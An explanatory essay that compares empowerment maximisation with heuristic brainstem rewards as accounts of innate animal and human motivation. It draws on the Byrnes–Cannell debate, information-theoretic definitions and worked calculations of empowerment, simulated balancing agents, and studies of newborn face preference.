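# Empowerment maximisation and heuristic rewards as explanations of innate motivation

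## Two explanations of unlearned motivation

Innate motivation consists of the wants that an animal or person has without learning them from experience. For example, babies like sweet tastes, and people who have never fallen from a height stay back from cliff edges. One explanation is that brains reward control over the future, called empowerment. Empowerment is roughly the number of distinguishable futures an agent could bring about by acting, and information theory defines it exactly. On this account, most specific wants, such as those for knowledge, money or play, come from a general motivation to keep options open. The rival explanation is that brains detect many specific, easily computed cues, such as sweetness or a face-like arrangement of dark blobs, and reward each one directly. On this account, evolution favoured these rewards because the cues once went with survival and reproduction.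 They are called heuristic rewards because the brain computes them from simple cues, without calculating the quantity that made the cues useful.

In the comments on his post *Is RL involved in sensory processing?*, Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues about how to make AI safe, gave an example that distinguishes the two accounts. A young prey animal is camouflaged against one kind of background, such as pale sand, and likes to stand on it. No predator has ever attacked the animal, so it cannot have learned this preference from close calls. The example also assumes that the superior colliculus, a region of the brainstem, computes a simple score for the scene in front of the animal, and that this score affects what the animal finds rewarding.

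Byrnes offered this as a supposition, but its parts are realistic. Baruchin and Schröder (2022), in *Reward modulates visual responses in mouse superior colliculus independently of arousal*, describe the mouse colliculus as a major recipient of visual input that controls innate approach and avoidance. Cuttlefish do the reverse and change their skin to suit the ground. Reiter and Laurent, in *Visual perception and cuttlefish camouflage*, treat this active camouflage as a direct readout of how the animal perceives texture. Changing skin is a different act from choosing where to stand, but it suggests that a nervous system can extract the sort of visual statistic such a preference would need.

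A defender of empowerment could count the young animal as a success for the theory. Death ends every option, so a liking for sand protects the animal's control over its future and could be called part of an approximate empowerment drive. Byrnes counts the animal as a failure for the theory, because its brain scores a picture and nothing in it estimates options. He wants to know what the brain is doing, and he treats the reason it evolved to do so as a separate matter. Jacob Cannell, his opponent in the thread, conceded most of this point. He replied that such an animal would at best be acting as if it sought empowerment, and that this description explains little more than saying it acts as if it maximised its genetic fitness.

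Cannell and Byrnes debated the two explanations on the forum LessWrong in 2022. Cannell, who writes about neuroscience and machine learning, had published his case by late October as *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. Byrnes answered in November with *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, which includes Cannell's replies within the text. Both accept that some cues and some curiosity are innate, and that people have a sex drive that empowerment does not explain.

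### Reward, value and fitness

Both explanations use terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial which actions bring reward. The central term is the reward function, the rule that turns an agent's situation into the signal from which it learns what to pursue. A child gets a good signal from biting into a ripe plum and a bad one from touching a hot pan, without choosing either response. An innate drive is a part of the reward function that the genome specifies, so it works before the relevant experience. Byrnes gives avoiding pain and eating sweets as examples, and he thinks that the hypothalamus and brainstem, two structures deep in the brain, perform most of the calculations for innate drives.

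Much of what people want is not in the reward function. A child brightens when she hears an ice-cream van because she has learned that ice cream often follows the tune. This learned estimate of the reward to come from a given state is called the value function. Byrnes gives money as an example. He likes having it because he has used it to get other things he likes, and he sees no need for an innate drive towards it.

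A world model is what an agent has learned about how its surroundings respond to its actions. The child knows that a cup pushed off the table falls, and that the van drives away if nobody comes out. An agent with a world model can plan by predicting the outcomes of different courses of action and comparing them. In Cannell's picture of a brain, a planner uses the world model to make these predictions and scores the outcomes by a built-in standard. The scores then train the value function, so that next time the animal can act without planning.

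Unlearned behaviour does not always imply an unlearned want. Byrnes imagines a robot with a learning system and separate firmware that takes over when the battery runs low and drives the robot to its charger. The firmware does not learn or provide any reward. He thinks much newborn behaviour works this way, with the brainstem acting on its own while the value function and world model start out blank. Cannell prefers to place the inborn knowledge in the value function and the actions that go with it. On either view, a single well-aimed act by a newborn does not show whether a reward was behind it.

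Inclusive fitness is an organism's genetic contribution to later generations, including its effects on relatives. A childless aunt who brings up her orphaned nephews increases her inclusive fitness, though no part of her brain needs to measure it. Cannell uses a rough calculation to explain why no brain could plan for it directly. Cannell puts reproduction some thirty-two years, or about a billion seconds, after birth. The fastest synchronised brain rhythms run at about a hundred cycles a second, so the goal is around 10<sup>11</sup> cycles away. Simulating an action's consequences that far ahead is hopeless for a human brain.

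Brains therefore need a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for another but can diverge from it. Cannell and Byrnes agree on this, but Cannell proposes mainly one general proxy, empowerment, alongside curiosity, while Byrnes expects a large collection of specific ones.

### Why a behaviour evolved and how it works

Biologists have a distinction that fits this dispute. In a 1961 essay on cause and effect in biology, Ernst Mayr separated the proximate causes of a behaviour, the immediate mechanisms that produce it, from its ultimate causes, the evolutionary history that gave the animal those mechanisms. Two years later, the ethologist Niko Tinbergen divided the study of behaviour into four questions: what causes a behaviour, how it develops in the individual, how it contributes to survival, and how it evolved.

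Those questions have different answers for the animal on the sand. A score computed in the colliculus causes the behaviour, which develops without any encounter with a predator. The behaviour helps the animal survive by hiding it, and it evolved because ancestors that stood in the right place left more offspring. "Standing on sand preserves the animal's options" answers the question about survival, and may well be true. But it would be equally true of an animal that calculated its options and of one that merely liked a texture, so it can't be used to distinguish between them.

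The same gap appears in adults. Byrnes describes a person who is quick to anger and slow to forgive. Other people learn not to cross her, and her reputation gives her more control over what happens to her. This benefit could explain why such temperaments exist, but it is not why she loses her temper, and she may never have noticed it.

Byrnes saw two ways to read Cannell's thesis as an account of human wants in general. The first is that the genome makes people want empowerment, and they learn during their lives that fun and curiosity are good ways of getting it. The second is that the genome makes people want to have fun and satisfy their curiosity, because those wants tended to raise empowerment. Under the first reading, someone who found a more efficient way to gain empowerment should be content to give up fun, whereas under the second, people want fun for its own sake. Byrnes could accept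 the second, evolutionary reading but strongly rejected the first. Cannell answered that he mostly meant the evolutionary one, because empowerment is too complex to compute exactly and, from early on, a brain must approximate it with little computation.

In his replies to the November post, Cannell returned to a much stronger claim. He argued that infants learn to control their limbs, and later other people, through a powerful general mechanism for learning empowerment.

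### Three claims about empowerment

Much of the confusion in the debate comes from running together three claims that need different evidence. It helps to give them names.

The *as-if claim* is only about behaviour. It says that animals act as if they maximised empowerment. Cannell takes it from Christoph Salge, Cornelius Glackin and Daniel Polani, who wrote in 2014 that evolved organisms "in absence of specific goals behave as if they were maximizing their empowerment". Cannell also quotes an older paper by Alexander Klyubin, Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, which gives the example of a bacterium. A bacterium in a sugary spot lives longer and can reach more places, so moving towards sugar increases its options. It has no brain with which to estimate anything, but the claim doesn't require one. One could test the claim by observing creatures under no pressure and checking whether they end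 up with more reachable outcomes than would be expected by chance, or from a simpler account such as "they go where the food is". Frequent, unforced choices that close off options would count against it. However, the exception for specific goals makes the claim harder to refute, because a hungry or frightened animal always has such a goal.

The *computation claim* is that brains contain a signal that estimates empowerment and serves as a reward. Of the three claims, only this one competes with heuristic rewards as an account of mechanism. The natural test is to change how much control an animal has while leaving the cues alone, or to change the cues while leaving control alone. For example, suppose the young animal is dyed dark, so that sand now exposes it. If its brain scores the texture of sand, it will go on liking sand, but if its brain estimates options, it should move to darker ground,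 though only after it has had some evidence that sand has become dangerous.

Byrnes suspected Cannell of sometimes arguing that because an action is in fact empowering, an animal with an empowerment drive would do it. That argument works only if the animal is omniscient. Any other animal must have come to expect, explicitly or not, that the action will empower it. Cannell replied that he had never assumed omniscience and that estimates of empowerment always depend on what the animal knows so far. The camouflage case is then evidence against his explanation, at least for this preference, because an animal that has met no predators has learned nothing that makes sand look safer than soil. The genome could encode the preference directly in the value function, but that would be a specific inborn cue.

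None of this rules out an empowerment signal elsewhere in the brain. Recordings could reveal one if activity in some region rose with the number of outcomes an animal could control while food and novelty stayed the same, and if the animal then worked to raise it. In the camouflage thread, Cannell thought such a signal probably exists, but he had not looked into it much and did not know where it would be. He was confident in defending a different signal, a reward for information gain, which is how much an observation improves the world model. He called this related to empowerment but distinct from it. Evidence that animals are curious therefore supports the computation claim only indirectly, if at all.

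The *selection claim* is that specific drives evolved because they tended to increase empowerment, which in turn tended to increase inclusive fitness. Testing it would require comparing species and reconstructing past conditions to find out whether animals with the drive kept more options open in the places where it evolved, and whether they had more descendants as a result. Byrnes is willing to say that fear of heights is part of an approximation to empowerment, since falling off a cliff is disempowering, but he doesn't see the use of saying it. One could equally call the fear an approximation to inclusive fitness, or simply say that it stops animals from falling off cliffs.

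His complaint seems fair wherever empowerment and fitness favour the same behaviour, as they do at the cliff edge. The selection claim adds to the explanation only where they diverge, and in the clearest such cases, sex and raising children, behaviour follows fitness rather than empowerment. Cannell allows for this by representing values as a tree, with inclusive fitness at the root, empowerment as the main branch and reproduction as a separate branch.

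Heuristic rewards are compatible with both the as-if claim and the selection claim. The animal on the sand satisfies both, even though its brain only scores a scene. So no number of examples of animals doing empowering things will distinguish between the two explanations.

### Three routes to a useful behaviour

In the discussion that followed his November post, Byrnes listed three possible reasons why most people do something that increases their empowerment. They may have an innate drive to do it, as with breathing or sex. They may have learned from experience that it leads to good things, as when someone checks the weather forecast before going out. Or they may have worked it out by reasoning or picked it up from the culture around them, as when people who have never been in prison take care to stay out of it.

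An empowerment signal in the brain, if there is one, would itself be an innate drive. Cannell thinks people learn most of their other wants through experience, guided by this drive, curiosity and a few inborn biases. He and Byrnes therefore disagree about how many innate drives there are and which familiar wants are among them. Even this disagreement is smaller than it sounds. When Byrnes guessed that a full description of the human reward function would run to thousands of lines of pseudocode, Cannell found that reasonable, and added that it was still very little compared with what is required by theories in which the genome specifies whole mental faculties.

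Byrnes also suggested ways of telling the routes apart. Very young animals cannot have reasoned their way to a behaviour. Trial and error cannot have taught a behaviour whose benefit arrives years later, such as play-fighting that prepares an animal for real fights. A behaviour looks innate if it persists where it gains nothing, as with anger at a fictional character. It also looks innate if a specific brain chemical can trigger it, as when an injection of the peptide AgRP makes an animal hungry. Heritable differences in how much people want something also suggest that the desire is innate.

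These tests are better at showing that something is innate than at showing what it is. On play-fighting, Cannell replied that an empowerment signal serves to estimate distant consequences, so excluding trial and error leaves both his explanation and Byrnes's possible. On heritability, he pointed out that genes could alter the relative weight of curiosity and control in a general reward function, and people would then differ in their interests without having a separate drive for each. Byrnes himself conceded a weakness in the argument from useless cases, since a person might have learned that a behaviour is usually useful without learning the exceptions.

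## How empowerment is defined and calculated

When Cannell answered Byrnes about play-fighting, he assumed that an animal could estimate its empowerment, a quantity that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined in 2005. Their paper *Empowerment* starts from the problem that natural selection gives individuals poor feedback, since an animal cannot learn from its own death and populations are often small. They suggested that animals might also have a utility function, a score that makes some situations preferable to others, that would be both local and universal. It is local if the agent can calculate the score from what lies near it, without a long history or knowledge of the whole world. It is universal if the same formula applies to every species and every kind of body.

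Their examples were sugar for the bacterium described earlier, social rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person. Rank doesn't help a bacterium, but all three give their owner more options. A high-ranking chimpanzee has a wider choice of mates. Players of the board game Othello follow a similar rule when they try to keep as many legal moves open as possible.

Counting an agent's available actions is not enough to measure its control, because a hundred actions may all end in the same way, and one action can have different results on different occasions. Klyubin and his colleagues therefore used information theory, the mathematics that Claude Shannon developed for sending messages over unreliable channels.

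### Actions as messages

Empowerment treats an agent as sending a message to itself. Its actions are the signal it sends, its later sensations are the signal it receives, and the world is the channel. An action made a real difference if the agent's later sensation reveals exactly which action it took, but the agent has no control over what it senses if the sensation contains no information about the action.

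Mutual information measures how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the result. It is defined as I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A), where A is the action, S′ is the result, and H is entropy, or average uncertainty. H(S′) is the uncertainty about the result before the action is known, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The unit is the bit, which is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely.

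Mutual information depends on how the agent chooses. An agent that always does the same thing sends no information, however many other things it could do. Channel capacity removes this dependence by taking the most informative way of choosing. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from actions to results:

E<sub>n</sub>(s) = max<sub>p(a)</sub> I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the agent's current state, A is a sequence of n actions, where n is called the horizon, S′ is the state or sensation at the end of the sequence, and p(a) is the agent's probability distribution over sequences. In nearly all of this work, the agent fixes the whole sequence before it starts acting.

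Because empowerment is defined as a maximum, it measures what an agent could do. An agent that seeks empowerment moves to a state with many possible futures and may then stay there without pursuing any of them. The later maximum occupancy principle instead rewards agents for visiting many states and taking many different actions.

### A grid with five actions

When the outcome of every action is certain, empowerment simplifies to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, illustrated this with an agent that moves on a square grid and senses its own position. At each step it can stay put or move one cell in any of four directions, but if it walks into a wall, it stays where it is.

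Two steps allow 25 sequences, but many end in the same place. Going north and then east leads to the same cell as going east and then north, and five sequences end where they began. In the open, the 25 sequences reach 13 different cells. The agent conveys the most information by choosing sequences so that all 13 cells are equally likely, which gives log<sub>2</sub> 13, or 3.70 bits. Choosing all 25 sequences equally often would give only 3.54 bits, because the agent would return to its starting cell too often. Walls reduce the number of reachable cells:

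| Starting position | Cells reachable in two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| In the open | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Beside a straight wall | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| In a corner | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| At the end of a corridor | 3 | 1.58 bits |

Klyubin and colleagues found that two-step empowerment ranged from 1.58 to 3.70 bits across a maze of 100 cells. An agent that moved towards higher empowerment would leave the dead ends and head for the junctions.

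They also put a box on an open grid and calculated the agent's empowerment over five steps. Without the box, the agent can reach 61 cells from anywhere, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. A box that it cannot move blocks some paths and lowers empowerment nearby, to 5.86 bits at worst. A box that it can push raises empowerment to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can now finish in the same cell with the box in different places. The researchers did not have to program in any interest in boxes. But if the agent's sensors do not detect the pushable box, its empowerment remains 5.93 bits everywhere.

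### Noise and ignorance

Suppose one button lights a red lamp and another lights a green one, but a loose wire swaps the lamps in one press out of ten. If the agent uses both buttons equally often, someone who doesn't know which button it pressed has 1 bit of uncertainty about which lamp will light. Knowing the button reduces this to 0.47 bits, so the choice of button carries 0.53 bits of information about the lamp, instead of the 1 bit it would carry without the fault. An error rate of one in ten removes almost half the information because the agent cannot tell in advance which presses will go wrong.

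Empowerment falls to zero if the wire swaps the lamps at random half the time, because the agent's choice of button then has no effect on which lamp is likely to light. It returns to one full bit if the wire swaps them every time, since the agent can press the opposite button.

Empowerment depends on what the agent knows as well as on how reliable its actions are. Suppose the wiring is normal on some days and reversed on others, at random. An agent that can tell which kind of day it is has 1 bit of empowerment, and an agent that cannot tell has none. In their review *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013, published as a book chapter in 2014) distinguish an agent's actual empowerment from the agent's own approximation of it. Actual empowerment depends on the agent's body and the world, while the approximation also depends on the quality of the agent's world model.

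An animal can act only on its own approximation of empowerment, which is a problem for empowerment as an explanation of innate wants. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent whose model is uncertain about the effects of actions will estimate its empowerment as low. They leave open how the agent could distinguish a truly random situation from one it does not yet understand. A newborn with a blank world model would face this problem everywhere. So even if the genome specified the empowerment formula perfectly, the resulting signal could give the animal little guidance about where to go unless it had already learned something or inherited part of its model.

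### The calculation

To calculate empowerment, an agent first needs a transition model, a world model that gives the probability of each result after each sequence of actions. It then needs to find the probabilities of choosing each sequence that make the result most informative about which sequence was chosen. The standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which starts with a guess at these probabilities and repeatedly improves it.

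*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives an example of how a round works. An agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one result and the last leads to another.

1. The algorithm gives every action the same probability, 1/100. The rare result then turns up once in a hundred times, and the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits.
2. For each action, it measures how far the action's results stand out from the average mixture of results. The measure is the average logarithm of the probability of a result under that action, divided by its probability in the mixture.
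3. It multiplies the action's probability by the exponential of that measure. Each of the 99 common actions gains a factor of 100/99, while the unusual one gains a factor of 100.
4. It rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The unusual action now has a probability of one half, and the other 99 share the rest. The mutual information is 1 bit, which is correct, since the agent really has two options.

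In this case one round is enough. With noisy actions the probabilities usually shift over many rounds, and the algorithm stops when its estimate hardly changes.

The agent repeats this calculation for each state it could enter next. The simplest controller then takes the action that leads to the state with the highest empowerment.

Empowerment is hard to calculate because there are so many possible action sequences. Five actions give 5<sup>n</sup> sequences of length n, which is 3,125 for five steps and about 9.8 million for ten. On an open grid, those 9.8 million sequences lead to only 221 different cells, so a program can list the cells and ignore the sequences. This shortcut fails when actions are noisy, because different sequences then produce overlapping distributions of results, which the algorithm has to compare. In the version that Jung and colleagues use, the computation in each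 round grows with the square of the number of sequences, or about 95 trillion pairs for ten steps. Salge and colleagues accept that this amount of computation is a problem for empowerment as an account of animal behaviour as well as for robots.

### Cheaper estimates

Most physical quantities, such as the angle of a limb, vary continuously, which creates a further problem. An agent that could set an angle and read it back exactly could store unlimited information in it, so its empowerment would be infinite. Any finite value for empowerment therefore depends on an assumption about noise.

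Jung and colleagues assumed that the possible results of each action sequence follow a bell-shaped distribution. Their program draws 200 samples from each distribution and checks how easily each sample could have come from the others. Sampling avoids a difficult integral but gives only an approximate answer. In one test, the program failed to balance a simulated bicycle from a particular starting position until the researchers increased the number of samples. The amount of noise also matters, because every action appears to have a distinct result when there is too little noise, and all the results blur together when there is too much. The researchers found suitable settings by trial and error. Sampling does not reduce the number of action sequences, and Salge and colleagues note that the method was too slow to run on a robot in real time.

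Their own faster method assumes that, over small ranges, results change in proportion to actions, which turns the problem into standard matrix algebra. However, it smooths over sudden new possibilities that exact empowerment detects well, such as coming within reach of a pushable box. Another shortcut, by Tom Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, keeps only the short sequences that contribute most to empowerment and builds longer ones from where those end. It can therefore miss a long sequence whose early steps contribute little.

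A third approach uses neural networks. Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, credit Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende with starting this work in 2015 by introducing an efficient approximation based on variational inference. Variational methods replace a quantity that is hard to calculate with a bound that a network can learn to tighten. For empowerment, a network can learn to guess the agent's action from the action's result. The better the guesses, the more information the result must contain about the action.

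In the loose-wire example, a perfect guesser that saw the red lamp would be 90% confident that the agent had pressed the red button, and the estimate would be the correct 0.53 bits. A poorly trained guesser that was only 60% confident would give 0.20 bits. The estimate is a lower bound on the true mutual information, so a low figure can mean either that the agent has little control or that the guesser has learned little. Even so, this may be the most plausible of these methods for a brain, which would only have to learn to recognise its own actions from their effects, without listing every sequence.

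### What empowerment-driven agents did

The best-known results come from balancing tasks. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) simulated a pole hinged to a cart. The agent could push the cart left or right with a fixed force, and at each step it chose the push that led to the state with the highest ten-step empowerment. The agent kept the pole upright without being given that goal.

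The agent's empowerment is high when the pole is upright because its pushes determine which way the pole moves. Once the pole leans past a critical angle, it falls whatever the agent does, so the agent's empowerment is zero. A pole leaning to one side while swinging back towards the vertical scored up to 0.07 bits more than an upright one, but the agent could not reach those states by its own pushes.

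Jung and colleagues tried three harder problems. In the first, a motor had to swing up a hanging pendulum but was too weak to lift it in one go. The agent rocked the pendulum back and forth until it was upright and held it there, nearly matching a controller they had optimised for that task. In the second, an agent riding a bicycle at constant speed stayed upright from a wide range of starting positions. In the third, a two-part robot, like a gymnast on a high bar but with power only at the hips, swung itself up into a handstand and stayed there.

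In these three tests, the researchers gave the agents a lot of help. They supplied the physics of each system, so the agents didn't have to learn what their actions would do. They also reduced the continuous range of forces to a few fixed choices and set the noise and horizon separately for each task, using the shortest horizon that produced the desired behaviour. The gymnast robot had three actions, one of which was a ready-made balancing controller. This controller worked only near the handstand, so the robot still had to get there, but the researchers had designed the fine control it needed to balance.

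In a further test, the pendulum agent had to learn its own world model. It settled into good behaviour after three episodes of 500 steps each. RMAX, a standard learning algorithm that was explicitly penalised for being away from the upright position, needed between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided up the possible states. Once both had settled, RMAX did somewhat better as measured by that penalty. The difference in speed can't be attributed to empowerment alone, because the empowerment agent also used a statistical method that generalises from a few examples, while RMAX had to visit its grid cells one at a time.

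Jung and colleagues also gave the empowerment agent an incentive to explore by raising the score of any action whose result the model could not yet predict well. Salge and colleagues say that empowerment is not designed for exploration, because an agent with high empowerment has no incentive to learn more, even if it knows little about the rest of its world. They regard empowerment as a complement to curiosity, which fits Cannell's view that brains have both.

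All three are survival tasks in a broad sense, since the agent must avoid states where its actions no longer make a difference. Empowerment helps much less when the goal is arbitrary. Jung and colleagues point out that maximising it would never lead an agent to hold a pendulum at a chosen angle or go to a chosen cell of a maze. In the maze, the agent would instead wait near the centre, which is fairly close to most goals.

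Klyubin and his colleagues also used empowerment as a measure of fitness in simulated evolution. They placed an agent on a grid with a signal source at the centre and evolved its sensors to give it the most control over what it sensed. Close to the source, the best sensors registered the agent's approximate position, but from 12 cells away they registered only the direction of the source. Selecting for empowerment can therefore fit a body to its surroundings. Because the researchers rewarded empowerment directly, the experiment does not show that selection for survival would raise it. Salge and colleagues propose a better test, which is to evolve agents for some other objective and see whether their empowerment rises anyway.

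### The choice of horizon

The value of empowerment depends on the chosen horizon, which is the number of steps the agent looks ahead. An agent in the middle of a sealed room of three by three cells can reach 5 cells in one step, the same number as in an open field, so if it looked only one step ahead it would have no reason to prefer the field. In two steps, it can reach 9 cells in the room and 13 in the field. In ten steps, it can still reach only 9 in the room but 221 in the field.

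A very long horizon causes the opposite problem. Given 100 steps in a 100-cell maze, an agent can get from any cell to any other, so every cell scores log<sub>2</sub> 100, or 6.64 bits. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", since agents that can do and perceive everything have no reason to prefer one place to another. Similarly, when they gave the pendulum's motor more power, the agent sometimes left the pendulum hanging because it could reach everything it needed from there.

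Researchers use short horizons in the hope that nearby options are a good guide to distant ones. In the 2005 maze, cells with high ten-step empowerment tended to be close to everywhere else. But as Salge and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has worked out when this holds in general, and anything just beyond the horizon, whether a useful tool or a cliff, has no effect on the calculated empowerment.

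This weakens Cannell's reply about play-fighting. The simulated agents looked about half a second to four seconds ahead, whereas the benefits of play-fighting may come years later. An empowerment signal would favour play only if the skills it builds also increased a young animal's options in the near future, or if the animal could estimate its options far ahead with less computation.

### Mirrors and echoes

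In the formula, S′ can be either a sensation or a state of the world. Klyubin and his colleagues chose sensations because an agent can't use control it never perceives. In their example, a neurosurgeon sees that you can make a particular neuron in your brain fire. If you never notice any effect, you won't know that you have this control.

Empowerment calculated from sensations can be high even when an agent cannot do anything useful. Suppose the agent from the grid is stuck in a hole, but a mirror shows which of its five actions it is attempting. Its five distinguishable sensations give it 2.32 bits, while an agent at the end of a corridor, which can walk out, has 1.58 bits over two steps. If an echo instead played back the last two attempts in order, all 25 sequences would sound different, giving 4.64 bits, well above the 3.70 bits of open floor. An agent that maximised this quantity would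 therefore choose the hole with the echo.

Klyubin and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which an animal living in total darkness can produce a flash that its own eyes detect. Selection for empowerment will preserve both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash is useful. Salge and colleagues describe the extreme version, an agent that can sense every action it has ever taken. It can tell all its action sequences apart wherever it is, so its empowerment is the same everywhere and can't guide its choices.

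Defining empowerment over states instead of sensations avoids the simplest cases where useless options count. Catenacci Volpi and Polani do this, and they assume that the agent can observe the whole state, in which case the two definitions agree. If the state is the agent's position, an agent stuck in a hole has zero bits of empowerment with or without a mirror. But somebody has to choose what the state includes, and if it includes posture or sound waves in the air, useless options count again. A designer can leave these out, but a brain starts with sensations and has to work out which differences matter. The genome might have to specify some of them, which would make the empowerment signal less general than it first appears.

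### The hypothesis about animals

The as-if claim described earlier comes from Salge and colleagues' Behavioural Empowerment Hypothesis, which is that evolved organisms act as if they maximised their empowerment when they have no specific goals. The weak version also covers animals that use some suitable approximation to empowerment, while in the strong version animals compute empowerment itself. Salge and colleagues note in a footnote that they do not propose the strong version for living things and mention it mainly because it matters for artificial agents.

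The people who developed the theory do not make the computation claim, and they are cautious about the weak version too. They say that existing work does not settle any of their hypotheses, and that the hypotheses may be too general to test experimentally until someone applies them to a particular situation. As a first step, they suggest showing that empowerment produces behaviour like that of real organisms in comparable circumstances. They also predict that people will tend to prefer situations with high empowerment. The simulations show that empowerment can produce sensible behaviour in some systems, but simulations of poles and pendulums give little evidence about what animals do when they have no particular goal.

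The condition "in absence of specific goals" also leaves a lot of room for heuristic rewards. Klyubin and colleagues wrote in 2008 that a universal utility might guide an organism wherever it had not yet developed more specific drives, and that during evolution this utility might "crystallize" into specialised drives if those proved relevant. An animal whose ancestors had undergone this process would want particular things for their own sake, without its brain needing to calculate empowerment.

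## How a brain could compute heuristic rewards

The specialised drives that Klyubin and colleagues imagined would need their own circuits, and Byrnes has proposed how such circuits work. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2025), he divides the brain into two parts. More than nine tenths of a human brain by volume, including the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, learns from scratch, meaning that its outputs are useless at first and become helpful only through experience. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, does many specific jobs specified by the genome, including calculating innate drives.

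On this view, a squirrel and a person have similar learning algorithms but different rewards. A squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts in autumn, while a person's might reward gaining status. Similarly, one machine-learning program can become good at chess or at Go, depending on which game its programmers reward it for winning.

### From a cue to a reward

The calculation starts with crude sensory processing outside the cortex. According to Byrnes, the superior colliculus processes sights in mammals, the inferior colliculus processes sounds, a nucleus in the medulla processes tastes, and the hypothalamus processes smells. Each circuit produces something like a score from 0 to 100% for how well the input matches a fixed pattern. The brainstem and hypothalamus combine these scores with signals about the state of the body. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain then send the resulting reward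 to the cortex and striatum, which learn from it.

The simplest formula for this is a weighted sum:

r = Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub>(b) · h<sub>i</sub>(s)

Here r is the reward, s is the sensory input, and h<sub>i</sub> is the score from detector i. The state of the body is b, and w<sub>i</sub> is that score's weight in that state. A positive weight makes a cue attractive and a negative one makes it unpleasant.

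Suppose an animal bites into a berry that scores 0.8 for sweetness and 0.3 for bitterness. Hunger raises the weight on sweetness from 1 to 5 and leaves the weight on bitterness at −4 (the numbers are invented):

| | Score | Contribution when hungry | Contribution when full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweetness | 0.8 | 5 × 0.8 = 4.0 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 |
| Bitterness | 0.3 | −4 × 0.3 = −1.2 | −4 × 0.3 = −1.2 |
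| Reward | | 2.8 | −0.4 |

The same berry is rewarding to a hungry animal and slightly unpleasant to a full one. The calculation doesn't refer to calories, survival or future options. It also needs no world model, so it avoids the problem a newborn would have in estimating its empowerment.

The learning parts of the brain then extend the reward to things that the detectors can't recognise. Suppose the hungry animal at first expects no reward from this kind of bush, and after each berry it moves its estimate halfway towards the reward it received. The estimate rises from 0 to 1.4, then to 2.1, then to 2.45. Soon the animal heads for the bush from a distance, although its brainstem has no bush detector.

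A plain sum of the rewards from each drive is probably too simple, because an animal that maximised it might spend all its time on whichever drive gave the most reward. Byrnes has suggested diminishing returns as one remedy. If the reward were the logarithm of eating plus the logarithm of social status, the animal would benefit from spending some time on each. A real reward function would presumably also contain thresholds and exceptions.

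### Why the detectors would be outside the cortex

The cortex is much better than the brainstem at recognising things, but Byrnes argues that the job falls to the brainstem because the genome can't use what the cortex learns. In a twelve-layer image-recognition network whose connections start out random, no neuron in the tenth layer stands for a person at first, and nobody can predict which one eventually will. If the visual cortex learns in a similar way, the genome can't specify which of its neurons to connect to a reward or an escape circuit. A detector that works from birth therefore needs its own fixed wiring.

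Mammals have two visual systems, one in the cortex and one in the superior colliculus. The neuroscientist David Linden has cited this duplication as an example of evolution's clumsy design. Byrnes thinks it is good engineering and says he would put both systems into an artificial brain.

However, the fixed detectors are crude. The colliculus is small and has low resolution, and a genome of about 25,000 genes has little room for a reliable tree detector. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes therefore rejects the theory that people have an innate liking for landscapes with water and trees. He thinks people instead enjoy scenes that score highly on some simple function of the visual input. He doesn't know what the function is, but an abstract painting might score as highly on it as a savannah.

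Such a detector could trigger a movement directly instead of contributing to a reward, like the firmware that drove Byrnes's robot to its charger. One way to distinguish the two is to test whether an animal learns something new because of the cue. If it learns to press a lever that makes the cue appear, or to avoid a place where the cue appeared, the cue is acting as a reward or punishment. Turning towards the cue or running from it doesn't show this, because the detector could trigger those movements directly.

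### Newborns and faces

The idea of an innate face detector goes back largely to *Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants* (Goren, Sarty and Wu, 1975). Forty newborns, with a median age of nine minutes, turned their eyes and heads further to follow a drawing of a face than to follow a scrambled face or a blank. Psychologists largely ignored the result, partly because other experiments had found no such preference in one-month-olds.

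In *Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline*, Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues (1991) repeated the test with 24 babies in their first hour of life, at an average age of 37 minutes. Each baby lay on the experimenter's lap under a large protractor. She held a white, head-sized shape in front of the baby and, once the baby was looking at it, moved it sideways at about five degrees per second. The shape had the features of a face, the same features scrambled, or no features. The experimenter could see only the backs of the shapes, so she did not know which one she was holding.

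The babies' eyes followed the face through 48 degrees on average, the scrambled face through 40 and the blank through 21. All the differences were statistically significant, but most of the gap between the face and the blank came from having any pattern. Arranging the features as a face added only eight degrees.

That small addition might have nothing to do with faces. Newborns see mainly coarse, high-contrast shapes, and they may look at faces only because faces are easy for them to see. *CONSPEC and CONLERN* (Morton and Johnson, 1991) discusses an experiment in which Kleiner tested this on 48 babies about two days old. A picture can be split mathematically into an amplitude spectrum, which describes how much coarse and fine detail it has, and a phase spectrum, which describes where the detail lies. Kleiner combined the amplitudes of a face with the phases of a lattice. If only visibility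 mattered, the babies should have looked equally at this hybrid and the face, but they spent 69% of the time on the face.

Morton and Johnson concluded that babies are born with some information about how a face is arranged, perhaps no more than three dark blobs in the right places. They called the mechanism Conspec. But visibility also matters a great deal. In another of their experiments, newborns responded far more strongly to a checkerboard designed to suit their eyesight than to the face. Researchers still dispute whether the preference is specific to faces, as *Face perception and processing in early infancy* (2015) describes. The case for an unlearned mechanism is stronger, since *Face detection mechanisms* (2024) reports the same bias in newly hatched chicks and in tortoises that had never seen a face.

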